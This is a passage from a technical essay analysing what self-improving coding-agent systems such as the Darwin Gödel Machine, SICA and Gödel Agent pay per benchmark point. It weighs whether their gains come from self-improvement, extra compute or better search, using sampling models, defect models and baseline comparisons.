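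The last factor is the history a system feeds back into its prompts, which Yin and colleagues call the main cost of Gödel Agent. Doubling the steps nearly quadruples the total history sent, as it does with the calls an agent makes on a single task. If history were the whole cost, going from 30 steps to 60 would raise a $15 bill to about $59. Meta Agent Search also puts its growing archive into each design prompt, but it makes only a few such calls for every hundred or more test attempts. SICA limits the history by giving parts of a job to sub-agents, which return a summary and discard the rest.

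### Why a point is not a constant unit

None of these prices adjusts for where on the scale a point was gained. An agent going from 20% to 21% can solve any one of the 80 tasks in every hundred that it failed before, while an agent going from 90% to 91% has only 10 left to choose from, and those are probably the hardest.

One alternative is the share of failures removed. For a rise from $p_0$ to $p_1$, that share is

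$$\frac{p_1-p_0}{1-p_0}$$

Another is the change in log-odds. The odds of success are the chance of solving a task divided by the chance of failing it, and the change in their natural logarithm is

$$\ln\frac{p_1}{1-p_1}-\ln\frac{p_0}{1-p_0}$$

A run that goes from 20% to 50% gains 30 points, removes 37.5% of failures (30 of 80), and raises the odds of success fourfold, from 1:4 to 1:1, or by 1.39 in log-odds. A run that goes from 68.3% to 78.3% gains 10 points, removes 31.5% of failures (10 of 31.7), and multiplies the odds by about 1.67, or adds 0.52 in log-odds. If both runs cost the same, the second costs three times as much per point and 2.7 times as much per unit of log-odds, but only 1.2 times as much per 1% of failures removed.

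| Gain | Points | Failures removed | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| DGM on SWE-bench, 20% → 50% | 30.0 | 37.5% | 1.39 |
| SICA on SWE-bench, 17% → 53% | 36.0 | 43.4% | 1.71 |
| DGM on full Polyglot, 14.2% → 30.7% | 16.5 | 19.2% | 0.98 |
| Hyperagents on Polyglot, 8.4% → 26.7% | 18.3 | 20.0% | 1.38 |
| Meta Agent Search on ARC, 8.0% → 13.7% | 5.7 | 6.2% | 0.60 |
| Meta Agent Search on MGSM, 39.0% → 53.4% | 14.4 | 23.6% | 0.58 |
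| Gödel Agent on MGSM, 28.0% → 64.2% | 36.2 | 50.3% | 1.53 |
| Example, 68.3% → 78.3% | 10.0 | 31.5% | 0.52 |

Which of the three measures is best depends on the purpose. Points are best for estimating how many more bugs an agent will fix. Someone who has to clean up after the failures may care more about the share removed. Log-odds helps compare gains from different starting scores, but it makes small gains near zero look large and has no finite value when a run starts at exactly zero.

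Hyperagents started at zero on one task, predicting whether a conference would accept a paper, and ended at 0.710. Always giving the same answer would normally score above zero, so the first agent was probably not producing usable answers, and much of the gain may have come from fixing the output. The system's score for designing a simulated robot's rewards rose from 0.060 to 0.372, but that result can't go in the table either because the score isn't a share of tasks solved.

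Both alternatives also assume that a perfect score is possible, but OpenAI's audit suggests that about 16 points on SWE-bench Verified are nearly impossible to earn. If the ceiling is 84%, going from 20% to 50% removes 47% of the avoidable failures and going from 68.3% to 78.3% removes 64%, so the 10-point gain is larger by this measure.

The model itself can set a lower limit on the gain. When Robeyns and colleagues ran SICA on competition maths and GPQA, they found little improvement. o3-mini alone scored 87% on the maths and 79% on GPQA, while the agent system averaged 76%, and they suspect that the added reasoning steps may have hindered the model. Spending more on that scaffold might not have raised the score at all.

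SICA was between 3.6 and 3.9 times cheaper than the DGM on all three measures, even when its whole $7,000 is counted towards SWE-bench. The two runs used the same benchmark and closely related models and started from similar scores, though they didn't use the same tasks. SICA's lower cost doesn't show that its search was better, since it also saved money by testing fewer agents on fewer tasks and stopping long attempts.

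The comparison between Meta Agent Search's own results depends much more on how the gain is measured. If $300 paid for the MGSM gain alone, a point cost about four times as much on ARC as on MGSM, but a unit of log-odds cost only 1.6 times as much. On Polyglot, the measure even affects whether Hyperagents gained more than the DGM. Their gains are about equal in points and in failures removed, but Hyperagents' gain is 40% larger in log-odds because it started from a lower score, though the DGM finished with the higher one.

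The SWE-bench runs cost far more than the question-answering runs under any of these conversions. Most of the difference comes from the price of each attempt, so it isn't evidence that Gödel Agent would find a better coding scaffold for $15 than the DGM found for $22,000.

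## Three explanations of the gains

A run with budget $C$ pays for $C/(e+t)$ children, where $e$ is the average cost of diagnosing and editing an agent and $t$ is the average cost of testing the result. If each child adds $g$ points to the final score on average, failures included, then

$$\text{gain} = \frac{C}{e+t}\cdot g$$

The DGM's SWE-bench run cost $22,000, or $275 for each of its 80 children, and each child added an average of 0.375 points. These figures don't show what produced the gain. The agents may have become better at editing themselves, 80 attempts may have been enough for some to succeed, or the search may have been good at choosing which agents to edit and test.

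### Self-improvement: better coders make better edits

Zhang and colleagues hold that agents become better editors as they become better coders. To fix a bug, an agent has to find the right file, change it without damaging the rest and check the result. It needs the same abilities to change its own scaffold. The starting agent, for example, has to write out a whole file again to change one line. A descendant with the string-replacement tool can make the same change in a few lines, which costs less and is less likely to break something. If they are right, $g$ should be higher for later agents than it would have been with the starting agent still doing the editing.

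This reasoning also explains the choice of coding benchmarks. Zhang and colleagues object that in earlier systems, including Gödel Agent, the benchmark tasks don't always require the abilities needed for self-improvement. An agent that gets better at reading comprehension may be no better at programming, so it is unclear how its gains would help it improve itself further.

Zhang and colleagues prefer an expensive method that keeps improving to a cheaper one that stops. The baseline without self-improvement, for example, costs less per point but is little help to someone who needs an agent that scores above 39%. They also point out that training language models was very expensive at first, and that many leading coding agents come from companies that employ full-time engineers to build them.

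"Darwin Gödel Machine" predicts that a DGM run will cost less as models improve and computation gets cheaper. Lower prices wouldn't strengthen the case for self-improvement, because they would equally reduce what rival methods pay for model calls. Better models could strengthen it if they gain more from editing their own scaffolds than from making more attempts.

Sakana AI has since made efficiency an explicit goal. In June 2026 it announced a laboratory for recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system's improvements to itself help it improve further. Sakana AI's *The Next Paradigm of Artificial Intelligence* promises "progress through ideas, not just compute", and heise online's *AIs that program themselves* quotes the company's expectation that "moderate, sample-efficient compute" should be enough. Sakana AI wants agents to work on the architecture of the models themselves, not only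 on scaffolds around frozen models. The Decoder's report calls the plan a plausible strategic bet, but one not yet proven to offset the advantage of large data centres.

The company cites ShinkaEvolve as one example of efficiency, saying it needed only 150 samples to solve problems that are intractable for brute-force search. But ShinkaEvolve uses language models to rewrite candidate solutions to a given problem, not its own search code, so its efficiency is better evidence for careful search than for self-improvement.

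### Compute: many attempts and a way to pick the best

The DGM may instead be mainly a large search, in which case spending the same money on simple sampling would do about as well. The strongest argument for this is that selection alone can make a best-so-far curve rise. Suppose a fixed agent rewrites the starting scaffold many times, and the true scores of the rewrites follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 points. On average, the best of 10 rewrites will score 7.7 points above the mean, the best of 100 will score 12.5 above, and the best of 1,000 will score 16.2 above. The best score keeps rising, though more and more slowly, even though no rewrite builds on another and the agent never improves.

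With that spread, simple sampling would fall far short of a 30-point gain unless its rewrites were more varied or it had some way to combine them. Alternatively, it could leave the scaffold unchanged and spend the money on sampling answers repeatedly. The no-self-improvement baseline is harder for the DGM to beat than simple sampling because, like the DGM, it keeps the archive.

The published case for compute comes from work on related systems, and none of the papers below claims that compute alone produced the DGM's gain. The closest is *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026), which studies systems that use language models to rewrite and recombine programs. Its simplest baseline asks a model for many independent programs and keeps the best. Another, sequential conditioned sampling, shows the model a random selection of earlier programs that ran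 successfully, without favouring high scorers. At least one of the two matched or beat a purpose-built system in every domain tested, including scaffold design, under the same budget limits.

Gideoni and colleagues attribute this to how the search is set up rather than to compute. They argue that the range of programs a search can reach, the expert knowledge in its prompts and the reliability of its tests matter more than the search method. People usually fix all three before the run begins. For the DGM, their argument would suggest that the frozen model and the benchmark set a limit on the score that many search methods could approach, but Gideoni and colleagues didn't test agents that modify themselves.

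El, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2025), in *Inefficiencies of Meta Agents for Agent Design*, question whether searches of this kind learn from their earlier designs. A search that doesn't is equivalent to a series of independent samples. They tested the approach behind Meta Agent Search and found that the designing agent did worse when shown all its earlier designs than when shown none. But it did better when shown only the best designs than when shown all of them. The DGM is closer to showing only the best, since each edit starts from a parent chosen partly for its score.

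*Recursive Harness Self-Improvement* (2026), which uses "harness" to mean scaffold, cites a more direct comparison. In that study, automatic scaffold evolution did not consistently beat parallel sampling (many separate attempts) or sequential refinement (repeated revision of an attempt) once the cost of the search counted towards a fixed budget. The paper concludes that optimising a scaffold can be worthwhile, but only if the search costs far less than evolving and testing a whole population of agents.

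### Search: which agents to test and what to show the editor

Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, accept that agents can become better at improving themselves, but argue that benchmark scores are a poor guide to which agents will. A low-scoring agent's descendants may end up much better than a high-scoring agent's. They call an agent's long-run value its clade metaproductivity (CMP), defined as the expected score of the best agent in its clade (the agent and all its descendants) at the end of the run.

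Nobody can observe that in advance, so the Huxley-Gödel Machine (HGM) estimates it by pooling the test results so far:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{CMP}}(a)=\frac{\text{tasks solved by } a \text{ and its descendants}}{\text{tasks attempted by } a \text{ and its descendants}}$$

Suppose agent A solved 30 of 60 tasks and its two children solved 20 of 60 each. Agent B solved only 24 of 60, but its two children solved 33 and 36. A's clade solved 70 of 180 tasks, or 39%, and B's solved 93 of 180, or 52%. The DGM's rule would pick A almost twice as often as B, because it counts an agent's working children but ignores their scores. The HGM would usually edit B. B isn't necessarily the better editor, since its children may do well simply because they inherited good code.

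Wang and colleagues also object to testing every new child immediately on a fixed set of tasks. A child that fails nine tasks in a row keeps using the budget, while a more promising older agent gets no further tests. The HGM runs one task evaluation at a time, so it can stop testing a weak agent early and use the budget on other agents.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mendel Gödel Machine*, keep the HGM's basic search but give the editor better evidence. In the DGM and the HGM, each edit responds to one agent's failure on one task. The Mendel Gödel Machine (MGM) can also show the editor the same agent's work on another task, or another agent's work on the same task. In their model, the chance that an edit repairs a fault is

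$$p = s\cdot\frac{\text{faulty parts among the suspects}}{\text{all suspects}}$$

where $s$ is the chance of repairing a faulty part once the editor has chosen it. Suppose a task depends on five parts of the scaffold, one of which is faulty, and $s$ is 0.8. With one failure to go on, the chance of a repair is 0.8 × 1/5 = 16%. If a second failed task depends on only two of those parts, including the faulty one, the chance rises to 0.8 × 1/2 = 40%. The editor is no more skilled than before, but it has fewer places to look.

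Comparing two failures works only if they have the same cause. Otherwise, the editor may miss the real fault. Liu and colleagues also assume in their simulations that every kind of edit costs the same, but a prompt with two task logs costs more than a prompt with one. The difference should matter little where testing accounts for most of the cost.

*Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (Fu, Kulanthaivelu and Yamada, 2026) focuses on what it costs to learn how good an agent is. Small tests are cheaper than full ones but less reliable. Before any full test, the paper's system, SIFT, has a language model compare each new agent's code with that of up to ten earlier agents. It uses the results to help decide which agents to edit and test next. Ten comparisons cost about $0.44, while a 50-task Polyglot test costs $6.

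*Better Harnesses, Smaller Models* (2026) identifies diagnosis as the bottleneck instead. More tests and more iterations help only when the editing model can propose good changes, which requires accurate evidence of what went wrong. So researchers who agree that the division of the budget matters still disagree about what to spend more on.

### Where the explanations overlap and where they conflict

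Self-improvement, compute and good search can all contribute to the same gain. Sakana AI itself says DGMs improve with more compute. Fu and colleagues call testing the bottleneck but also say improvements compound, because each edit changes the code that directs the model. The University of Cambridge's *who evaluates the evaluator* (2026) says the level at which self-improving systems stop improving depends on both how good they are and how well they measure improvement.

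The compute and search explanations are harder to reconcile. Gideoni and colleagues agree with the HGM and SIFT papers that noisy tests are a problem. But if random sampling does as well as an elaborate search, there is little point in refining the rule for choosing parents.

The explanations conflict over what would happen if one ingredient were missing, which leads to four questions:

1. **What does a rising marginal cost show?** If compute explains the gain, the cost rises because each further improvement takes more draws. If self-improvement does, the remaining tasks may be getting harder faster than the editors improve, but the cost should still rise more slowly than it would with a fixed editor. If the search is at fault, a better choice of agents and tests should delay the rise without a change of model. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) reports that methods built on repeated proposals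 and tests lose some of their early advantage as budgets grow, which fits more than one of these accounts.

2. **What happens at equal budgets?** If compute is enough, simple sampling should finish about level with the self-modifying run. Self-improvement should put the DGM ahead of both repeated sampling and a fixed editor with an archive, and the lead should grow with the budget as gains compound. If search matters most, the result depends on how well each method spends its money, and a badly run self-modifying search could lose to a well-run fixed editor. *Where Does Harness-Optimization Value Live?* (2026) reports a tie between evolved and unmodified scaffolds at equal budgets, but warns against concluding that evolution does nothing.

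3. **Do edits get better per unit spent?** A direct test would give an early agent and a late one the same code to edit, with the same evidence and budget. The late agent's edits should raise the score more if self-improvement is at work, and about equally if it isn't. On the search account, giving the early agent better evidence should improve its edits too. A rising score can't settle this, since, as Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, point out, repeated optimisation alone does not establish recursive improvement.

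4. **Does the gain last?** If the agents have acquired better general coding tools and habits, their scaffolds should also help on held-out tasks and with other models. If the search mostly picked lucky scores, much of the gain should disappear on new tasks, and more accurate testing during the run should reduce that loss. Repeated sampling can produce a real gain, but the user has to pay for the extra attempts again on every new task. A scaffold keeps its improvements without another search, although it may cost more to run, and El and colleagues found that automatically designed agents rarely repaid their design cost.

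## What a rising cost per point can and cannot show

In the DGM's SWE-bench run, the later points cost at least 1.5 times as much as the earlier ones, and at least five times as much if the agent numbers include every child. This increase does not show that the gains came mainly from making more attempts, with the easy gains coming first and the rest coming only from more compute. Costs would rise in a search that only makes more attempts, but they would also rise in one where each agent builds on the work of earlier ones, and even in one whose agents become better editors.

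### Sampling alone makes points dearer

Suppose one fixed agent rewrites the starting scaffold again and again, no rewrite builds on another, and the search keeps the best. Let $F(x)$ be the chance that a rewrite scores below $x$, and $M_n$ the best score among $n$ rewrites. The next rewrite lifts the best score past the level $x$ only if all $n$ earlier ones fell below $x$ and the new one lands above it. The chance of that is $F(x)^n(1-F(x))$. Adding it up over all levels gives the expected gain from one more rewrite:

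$$E[M_{n+1}]-E[M_n]=\int F(x)^n\,(1-F(x))\,dx$$

Wherever a gain is still possible, $F(x)$ is below 1, so $F(x)^n$ shrinks as $n$ grows, and the expected gain shrinks with it. If every rewrite costs the same, the cost per expected point therefore rises with each one, whatever the distribution of scores.

For example, suppose the scores follow a bell curve around the starting agent's score, with a standard deviation of 8 points, and each child costs $275, the DGM's average.

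| Children so far | Expected best score above the mean | Cost since the previous row | Price per point since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 12.3 points | $2,750 | about $220 |
| 20 | 14.9 points | $2,750 | about $1,050 |
| 40 | 17.3 points | $5,500 | about $2,340 |
| 80 | 19.4 points | $11,000 | about $5,170 |

A point gained from the last 40 children costs about 23 times as much as one from the first 10, although the editor, the tests and the model are the same throughout. This ratio depends on the children's average score but not on their 8-point spread, since doubling the spread would halve every price. If the average child scored 5 points below the starting agent, the first 10 would gain only about 7 points, at roughly $370 per point, and a point from the last 40 would cost about 14 times as much.

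The DGM's figures are compatible with this kind of rise. Agent 24 was either the 24th child or roughly the 47th. With the same bell curve, the points gained after the 24th of 80 children would cost nine or ten times as much as those gained before it. After the 47th child, they would cost about eight times as much. The DGM's minimum ratios of 5 and 1.5 are lower, but the actual ratios could be higher.

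The DGM's best agent appeared after iteration 56, which is also consistent with the gain coming from sampling. If the children are independent draws, each is equally likely to be the best, so the best agent comes from the last 24 of 80 in 30% of runs.

The size of the gain is harder to explain by sampling. For the best of 80 independent rewrites to gain 30 points, the rewrites' scores would need a standard deviation of about 12 points. That much variation is possible, since two of the DGM's versions of a finer editing tool scored 17 points apart, though they may not have started from the same code.

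### Building on earlier edits can do the same

Liu and colleagues use a simple model of a search in which edits accumulate. A scaffold has $L$ parts, each either right or wrong, and $d$ of them are wrong. Each task depends on $k$ parts, and the agent solves it only if all of them are right. The chance of solving a task is then

$$P(\text{solved})=\left(\frac{L-d}{L}\right)^k$$

In the simulations, $L$ is 100 and $k$ is 5, so an agent with 20 defects solves 0.8⁵ = 33% of tasks, and one with 10 defects solves 59%.

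They built the model to compare kinds of evidence for the editor, but it can also be used to work out a price per point. Suppose an editor of constant skill checks four parts at random in each edit and repairs a quarter of the faulty ones it finds, and the search discards any edit that does damage. On average, each edit removes 1% of the remaining defects. Halving the number of defects then takes about 69 edits, regardless of how many defects there are to begin with. At $275 per edit, that costs about $19,000.

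| Average number of defects | Score | Points gained | Price per point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 → 20 | 7.8% → 32.8% | 25.0 | about $760 |
| 20 → 10 | 32.8% → 59.0% | 26.3 | about $720 |
| 10 → 5 | 59.0% → 77.4% | 18.3 | about $1,040 |
| 5 → 2.5 | 77.4% → 88.1% | 10.7 | about $1,770 |

The price dips slightly and then climbs, because two effects work against each other. As the defects become rarer, the editor finds fewer of them. But each repair is worth more, because the other parts that a task needs are more likely to be right already. One repair adds about 0.6 points when 40 defects remain, 2.0 when 20 remain and 4.1 when 5 remain. The points gained per edit are proportional to

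$$\frac{d}{L}\left(1-\frac{d}{L}\right)^{k-1}$$

which is largest when $d = L/k$. In this example, that means 20 defects and a score of 33%. Above that score, the growing scarcity of defects outweighs the higher value of each repair.

This editor's cost per point changes by only about 10% between scores of 20% and 50%, the DGM's range, so the example doesn't reproduce the DGM's rise in cost per point. Adding a limit set by the frozen model would bring the example closer. If even a perfect scaffold could solve only 60% of the tasks with that model, a point above agent 24's score of 40.5% would cost about 1.7 times as much as a point below it. That ratio fits one reading of the DGM's figures, in which it is at least 1.5, but not the other, in which it is at least five.

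An editor that becomes more skilled can delay the rise in cost per point. To keep that cost constant as the number of defects falls from 10 to 5, the share of defects it repairs per edit has to grow by 61%. The share has to grow by 80% as defects fall from 5 to 2.5, and it has to nearly double with each further halving. If the share grows faster than this, the cost per point falls.

Zhang and colleagues assume that agents become better editors as their benchmark scores rise. If editing skill rose in exact proportion to the score, it would grow by 31%, about half of what is needed, while the defects fell from 10 to 5. Even real self-improvement of that strength would therefore only delay the rise in price, which would start at a score of 59% instead of 33%.

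The outcome also depends on what information the editor has. The DGM's editors work from a failed task, and in this model a failure means that at least one of the task's five parts is wrong. An editor that picks one of those parts at random therefore has at least a 20% chance of finding a defect, however few remain. As the number of defects falls from 20 to 5, that chance falls only from 30% to 22%, while the value of a repair doubles. The editor's cost per point falls by about a third, even if its skill stays the same.

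If edits also break working parts, the cost per point can rise instead of fall as defects are fixed. In Liu and colleagues' simulations, an edit repairs a faulty part 25% of the time and breaks a working one 5% of the time. At those rates, if no harmful edits were screened out, a point would cost about a fifth more with 5 defects left than with 20.

Real scaffolds are more complicated than the model, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge. Some parts matter more than others, and some features help only once another is in place. Nobody has measured how many parts of a scaffold a SWE-bench task depends on, so the model can't predict where in a real run the cost per point should change direction.

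### Feedback can be real and still too weak

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) study how strong such feedback must be before progress speeds up by itself. They model AI research as a whole, where better algorithms lead to more capable models, which help find better algorithms. They call an acceleration self-sustaining if it needs no growth in outside inputs such as researchers or training compute.

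Their condition uses elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in an output when an input rises by 1%. The acceleration sustains itself if the product of three of them is above 1:

$$\begin{aligned}&\text{return to research}\\ &\times\ \text{response of research effort to AI capability}\\ &\times\ \text{response of capability to algorithmic efficiency}\ >\ 1\end{aligned}$$

When the feedback is below 1, improvements can still help produce more improvements, but each further percent takes more effort than the last. Suppose every 1% gain in algorithmic efficiency makes further progress 0.8% faster. Doubling the efficiency then makes progress 1.74 times as fast, but each further 1% gain is twice as large in absolute terms, so it takes 15% longer. Without feedback, it would take 100% longer. If monthly spending is constant, a gain that takes longer also costs more. A rising cost per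 percent therefore suggests that the feedback is below 1, but it doesn't show that there is no feedback.

Cunningham and colleagues make a rough estimate with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. They put the return to research at 1 and the response of capability to efficiency at 6.5. The condition then requires each extra index point to raise research productivity by at least 15%. Anthropic's engineers reported that AI had made them about four times as productive after a rise of 16 index points, which works out at 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues consider even the fourfold figure very likely too high. They conclude that current feedback loops do not meet this condition but appear to be getting stronger.

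This conclusion depends heavily on uncertain inputs. The return of 1 comes from assuming that algorithmic efficiency and research effort both triple every year. The paper also cites an estimate that efficiency improves tenfold a year. If that is right and effort still triples, the threshold drops to about 7%, and the 9% would be enough. But research effort may be growing faster than assumed, which would raise the threshold again.

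These numbers describe companies that train new models, so none of them applies directly to the DGM. The DGM keeps its model frozen and can feed back only improvements to the scaffold.

### Reasons that lie in the tests, the prices and the model

Both worked examples keep the cost of a child at $275 and let the gain per child shrink. In a real run, the cost of a child can rise too. The DGM's tests can make this happen in three ways:

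- A child strong enough for the 200-task test costs $1,167 to test instead of $350, and no child can qualify until the run has produced agents that good.
- A failed child costs at most $58 to test and a working one at least $350. If later parents have more working children, the average test becomes more expensive, although the extra survivors also give the search more chances of a gain.
- Stronger agents often do more work on each task, for instance by making several attempts. In SICA's run, the average cost per task rose by 15% between the starting agent and the best one.

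Together, these effects can be large. Suppose 40% of the early children survive and none qualifies for the longest test, of 200 tasks, so the average child costs $175 to test. Later, 60% survive, a fifth of those qualify for the longest test, and each attempt costs 50% more. The average child now costs $497 to test, and the price per point has nearly tripled with no change in the gain per child. These shares are hypothetical because Zhang and colleagues don't report survival or spending by stage of the run. They plot the score against iterations, which avoids this problem because every iteration counts equally, whatever it costs.

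Luck can distort the curve even when it is plotted that way. If an agent's true solve rate is 20%, its score on 60 tasks has a standard error of up to 5 points. The highest score among ten equally good agents could therefore be up to 8 points too high on average. These gains look cheap early in a run, and later agents then have to beat an inflated score. The true effect is probably smaller, because every child agent faces the same tasks, and some tasks are reliably easy or hard for all of them. The 200-task test also corrects part of the error.

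Scores also become harder to raise near a ceiling, but whether this matters between 20% and 50% depends on how one measures progress. If each dollar removes the same share of the remaining failures, points become more expensive throughout the run, and a point costs 1.6 times as much at 50% as at 20%, or 1.9 times if the highest achievable score is 84%. If each dollar instead adds the same amount of log-odds, a point costs about a third less at 50% than at 20%, and points start to become more expensive only after 50%, the score at which the DGM's run ended.

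Zhang and colleagues name the frozen model as an inherent limit on what the DGM can achieve. In their tests, the best SWE-bench agent's scaffold solved 33.0% of the tasks with o3-mini, 50.0% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 59.5% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. As a run approaches the most that its model can do, the cost per point rises whether the gains come from sampling, self-improvement or good search. Continuing from the same archive with a stronger model would help show how much of the rise comes from this limit.

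### Observations that do separate the explanations

We would expect the cost per point to rise eventually whether the gains come from independent sampling, a fixed editor that builds on earlier edits, or editors that improve, so other observations are more useful for telling them apart.

| Observation | Independent sampling | Fixed editor building on earlier edits | Editors that improve |
|---|---|---|---|
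| The price per point rises | Always, on average | Eventually | Eventually, but later |
| The best agent appears late | Quite possible | Likely | Likely |
| The price per point falls over a long stretch | No, on average | Possible | Possible |
| Ten or more new best scores in 80 children | Very unlikely | Possible | Possible |
| Late agents edit the same code better than early ones | No | No | Yes |
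| The run beats a fixed editor with an archive at equal spending | No | No | Yes |

A long fall in the price per point would be strong evidence against independent sampling, if the children themselves had not become cheaper. It wouldn't prove that the editors were improving, because an editor of constant skill can produce the same fall when it works from failed tasks. A single run is also weak evidence either way, because so few children set a new best score that the price can easily fall for a while by chance. With independent draws, the $n$th child has a $1/n$ chance of setting a new best, so 80 children should produce about five new bests, with a standard deviation of about two.

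The number of new bests is a useful test for independent sampling, because the expected number is five however the scores are distributed. A run with ten or more would be hard to explain as independent sampling, but it wouldn't show whether the editors had improved or had only inherited better code.

The raw gain per edit over time is a misleading measure of whether the editors improve. In the defect model, an editor that becomes twice as skilled makes no more repairs if only half as many defects remain. Comparing each child's score with its parent's is also misleading, because the search favours parents with high scores, some of which were lucky, so an equally good child will often look worse. Giving early and late agents the same code to edit avoids both problems, but Zhang and colleagues don't report such a test.

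The number of working children also measures the quality of the edits. The DGM run had 41 out of 80, compared with 26 when the starting agent made every edit. If the children were independent, chance would produce a gap this large less than 2% of the time, but children of the same parent share most of their code, so the evidence is weaker than that. The no-archive baseline also had 26 working children, even though its agents edited themselves, so self-modification alone did not raise the number. Comparing the first and last 40 children would show whether the share of working children grew during the run.

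Comparing scores at equal spending avoids most of the problems with interpreting the curve's shape. With the rates assumed in the two worked examples and a starting score of 20%, $22,000 would take the independent sampler to about 39% and the blind editor of constant skill to about 52%. Neither gets better at editing along the way. A self-modifying run that reached 50% with the same spending would therefore beat the sampler, but this would not show that its editors had improved. To show that, the run would also have to beat a fixed editor that keeps an archive and spends the same amount.

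## Whether equal spending without self-modification does as well

Besides the no-self-improvement and no-archive baselines, Zhang and colleagues tested a version of the DGM that always edits the best agent so far, as SICA does.

| Variant | SWE-bench score | Gain from 20% | Stated bill | Cost per point | Polyglot score (start: 14%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full DGM | 50.0% | 30.0 points | $22,000 | $733 | 38.0% |
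| Always editing the best agent | 39.7% | 19.7 points | not published | unknown | 30.0% |
| No self-improvement | 39.0% | 19.0 points | $10,000 | $526 | 28.0% |
| No archive | 23.0% | 3.0 points | $10,000 | $3,333 | 14.0% |

The baseline without self-improvement, which used a fixed editor and an archive, gained 19 points on SWE-bench and 14 on Polyglot, about three-fifths of the full system's gains of 30 and 24. Self-modification without an archive gained almost nothing, because every bad edit became the starting point for the next one. The self-modifying run that always edited the best agent ended less than a point above the fixed editor. In these runs, self-modification added much only when the search also kept weaker agents available for further editing.

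### Equal iterations, unequal bills

The full DGM and the baseline without self-improvement each ran for 80 iterations, but the full DGM cost $12,000 more and scored 11 points higher, which is about $1,091 per extra point. If the baseline had also been given $22,000, it would have matched the full DGM if its additional $12,000 had bought points at that price. That price is about twice the $526 per point the baseline averaged on its first $10,000, but a doubling wouldn't be unusual, given how much the cost per point rose within the DGM run.

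Zhang and colleagues reply that the baseline had stopped improving, and report that its gains "taper off quickly" after the early iterations.

A flat stretch is fairly weak evidence that a search has finished, though. With only about five new bests expected in 80 independent draws, long flat stretches would be normal. At the baseline's average of $125 per iteration, $12,000 would buy 96 more children. There would then be a 55% chance (96/176) that the best of all 176 came from the last 96. The expected gain would be only about 2 points if the scores had the 8-point spread assumed in the earlier sampling example. A fixed editor that builds on an archive might gain more, but it would need 11 points to catch up.

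Continuing the baseline to $22,000 would show whether it matches the self-improving agent at equal spending in this pair of runs. The baseline's best score would have stayed at or above 39.0%, so self-improvement added at most 11 points at equal spending here, a little over a third of the total gain.

A cheaper test is to look up the full DGM's best score when it had spent $10,000. That would be near iteration 36 if it spent the same on every iteration. Agent 24, which scored 40.5%, gives a partial answer:

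- If agent 24 was the 24th child, the full DGM had passed the baseline's final score after about $6,600, or two-thirds of the baseline's cost.
- If agent 24 came from around iteration 47, it would fall within the first $10,000 only if those iterations cost less than $213 each. That is quite possible, because the early children were cheap to test.

The full DGM was therefore probably level or slightly ahead at $10,000. But agent 24 would give it a lead of only 1.5 points, or three tasks out of 200. The logs published by Zhang and colleagues might be enough to work out when agent 24 was created and estimate the spending up to that point.

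### One run of each

Zhang and colleagues report one SWE-bench run for each variant. If the full DGM's 50.0% and the baseline's 39.0% both come from 200 tasks, the 11-point gap has a standard error of about 5 points. The gap is a little over twice its standard error, so luck in the final tests probably doesn't explain all of it.

Luck during the search could matter more. Two of the DGM's attempts at a finer editing tool ended 17 points apart, more than the gap between the two runs. A baseline run that never found a good version of that tool would finish well behind, even if the starting agent was as good at editing as its descendants.

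The Polyglot runs are somewhat reassuring, because all three full DGM runs ended far above the baseline's 28.0%. But Zhang and colleagues report no repeats of the baseline and no cost for either variant on Polyglot. Running the full DGM and the no-self-improvement baseline two more times each on SWE-bench would cost about $64,000, which probably explains why they didn't.

The variants also share more than the archive. If o1 wrote the diagnoses in all of them, as it did in the full DGM, the fixed editor was working from the advice of a stronger reasoning model. Its 19-point gain would then reflect a search guided by good advice, rather than compute alone.

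### What $22,000 buys in plain attempts

With repeated sampling at $5.83 per attempt, $22,000 buys about 3,770 attempts, or nearly 19 for each of the 200 tasks.

Coverage is the share of tasks that at least one attempt solves. If $p_i$ is the chance that one attempt solves task $i$, then after $k$ independent attempts at each of $N$ tasks the expected coverage is

$$\text{coverage}(k)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[1-(1-p_i)^k\right]$$

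The starting agent solves 20% of the tasks in one attempt. If it had a 20% chance on every task, 19 attempts would raise coverage, the share of tasks solved at least once, to 98.6%. If it solved only the same 20% of tasks every time, coverage would stay at 20%. Actual coverage is somewhere between these figures, but it can't be calculated from the agent's average score alone.

High coverage helps little without a way to tell which attempt worked. Picking one attempt at random gives an expected score of 20%, whether there are 19 attempts or one. Selecting with the benchmark's hidden tests would identify the correct fix, but the resulting score would just be the coverage, and a developer with a new bug has no such tests.

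The DGM also uses the hidden tests to score child agents and diagnose failures. But it uses them to choose a scaffold, which then works on each task without access to them. Repeated sampling requires a separate choice among samples for every task.

Let $q$ be the share of the gap between a random choice and a perfect choice that the selection method closes. The final score is then

$$\text{score}=\text{random choice}+q\,(\text{coverage}-\text{random choice})$$

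To get from 20% to 50%, the starting agent would need 80% coverage if $q$ is one half, or 50% coverage if selection is perfect.

### A repeated-sampling system on the same benchmark

The figure of one half comes from CodeMonkeys, a system the Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab released in early 2025. It scored 57.4% on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for about $2,292. CodeMonkeys is a useful comparison because its main model is from the same generation as the DGM's, although current models score much higher in a single attempt.

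CodeMonkeys has a small model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, read every Python file in the project except the tests and mark the relevant ones. Claude ranks those files, and the best-ranked go into the prompt, up to 120,000 tokens. Claude then writes a test for the bug and a fix, and revises each over up to eight rounds using the results of running the code. The system does this ten times per task. It then runs Claude's tests on the ten fixes, keeps the three that pass the most, and has Claude write more tests to choose among them.

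| Stage | Cost | Share of the bill |
|---|---|---|
| Finding and ranking files | $354 | 15% |
| Writing tests | $440 | 19% |
| Writing fixes | $1,366 | 60% |
| Choosing a fix | $132 | 6% |

At least one of the ten fixes was correct for 69.8% of the tasks. The Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab says its selection method closes about half of the gap between random and perfect choice, which implies that choosing at random would have scored around 45%. So sampling and selection together added about 12 points.

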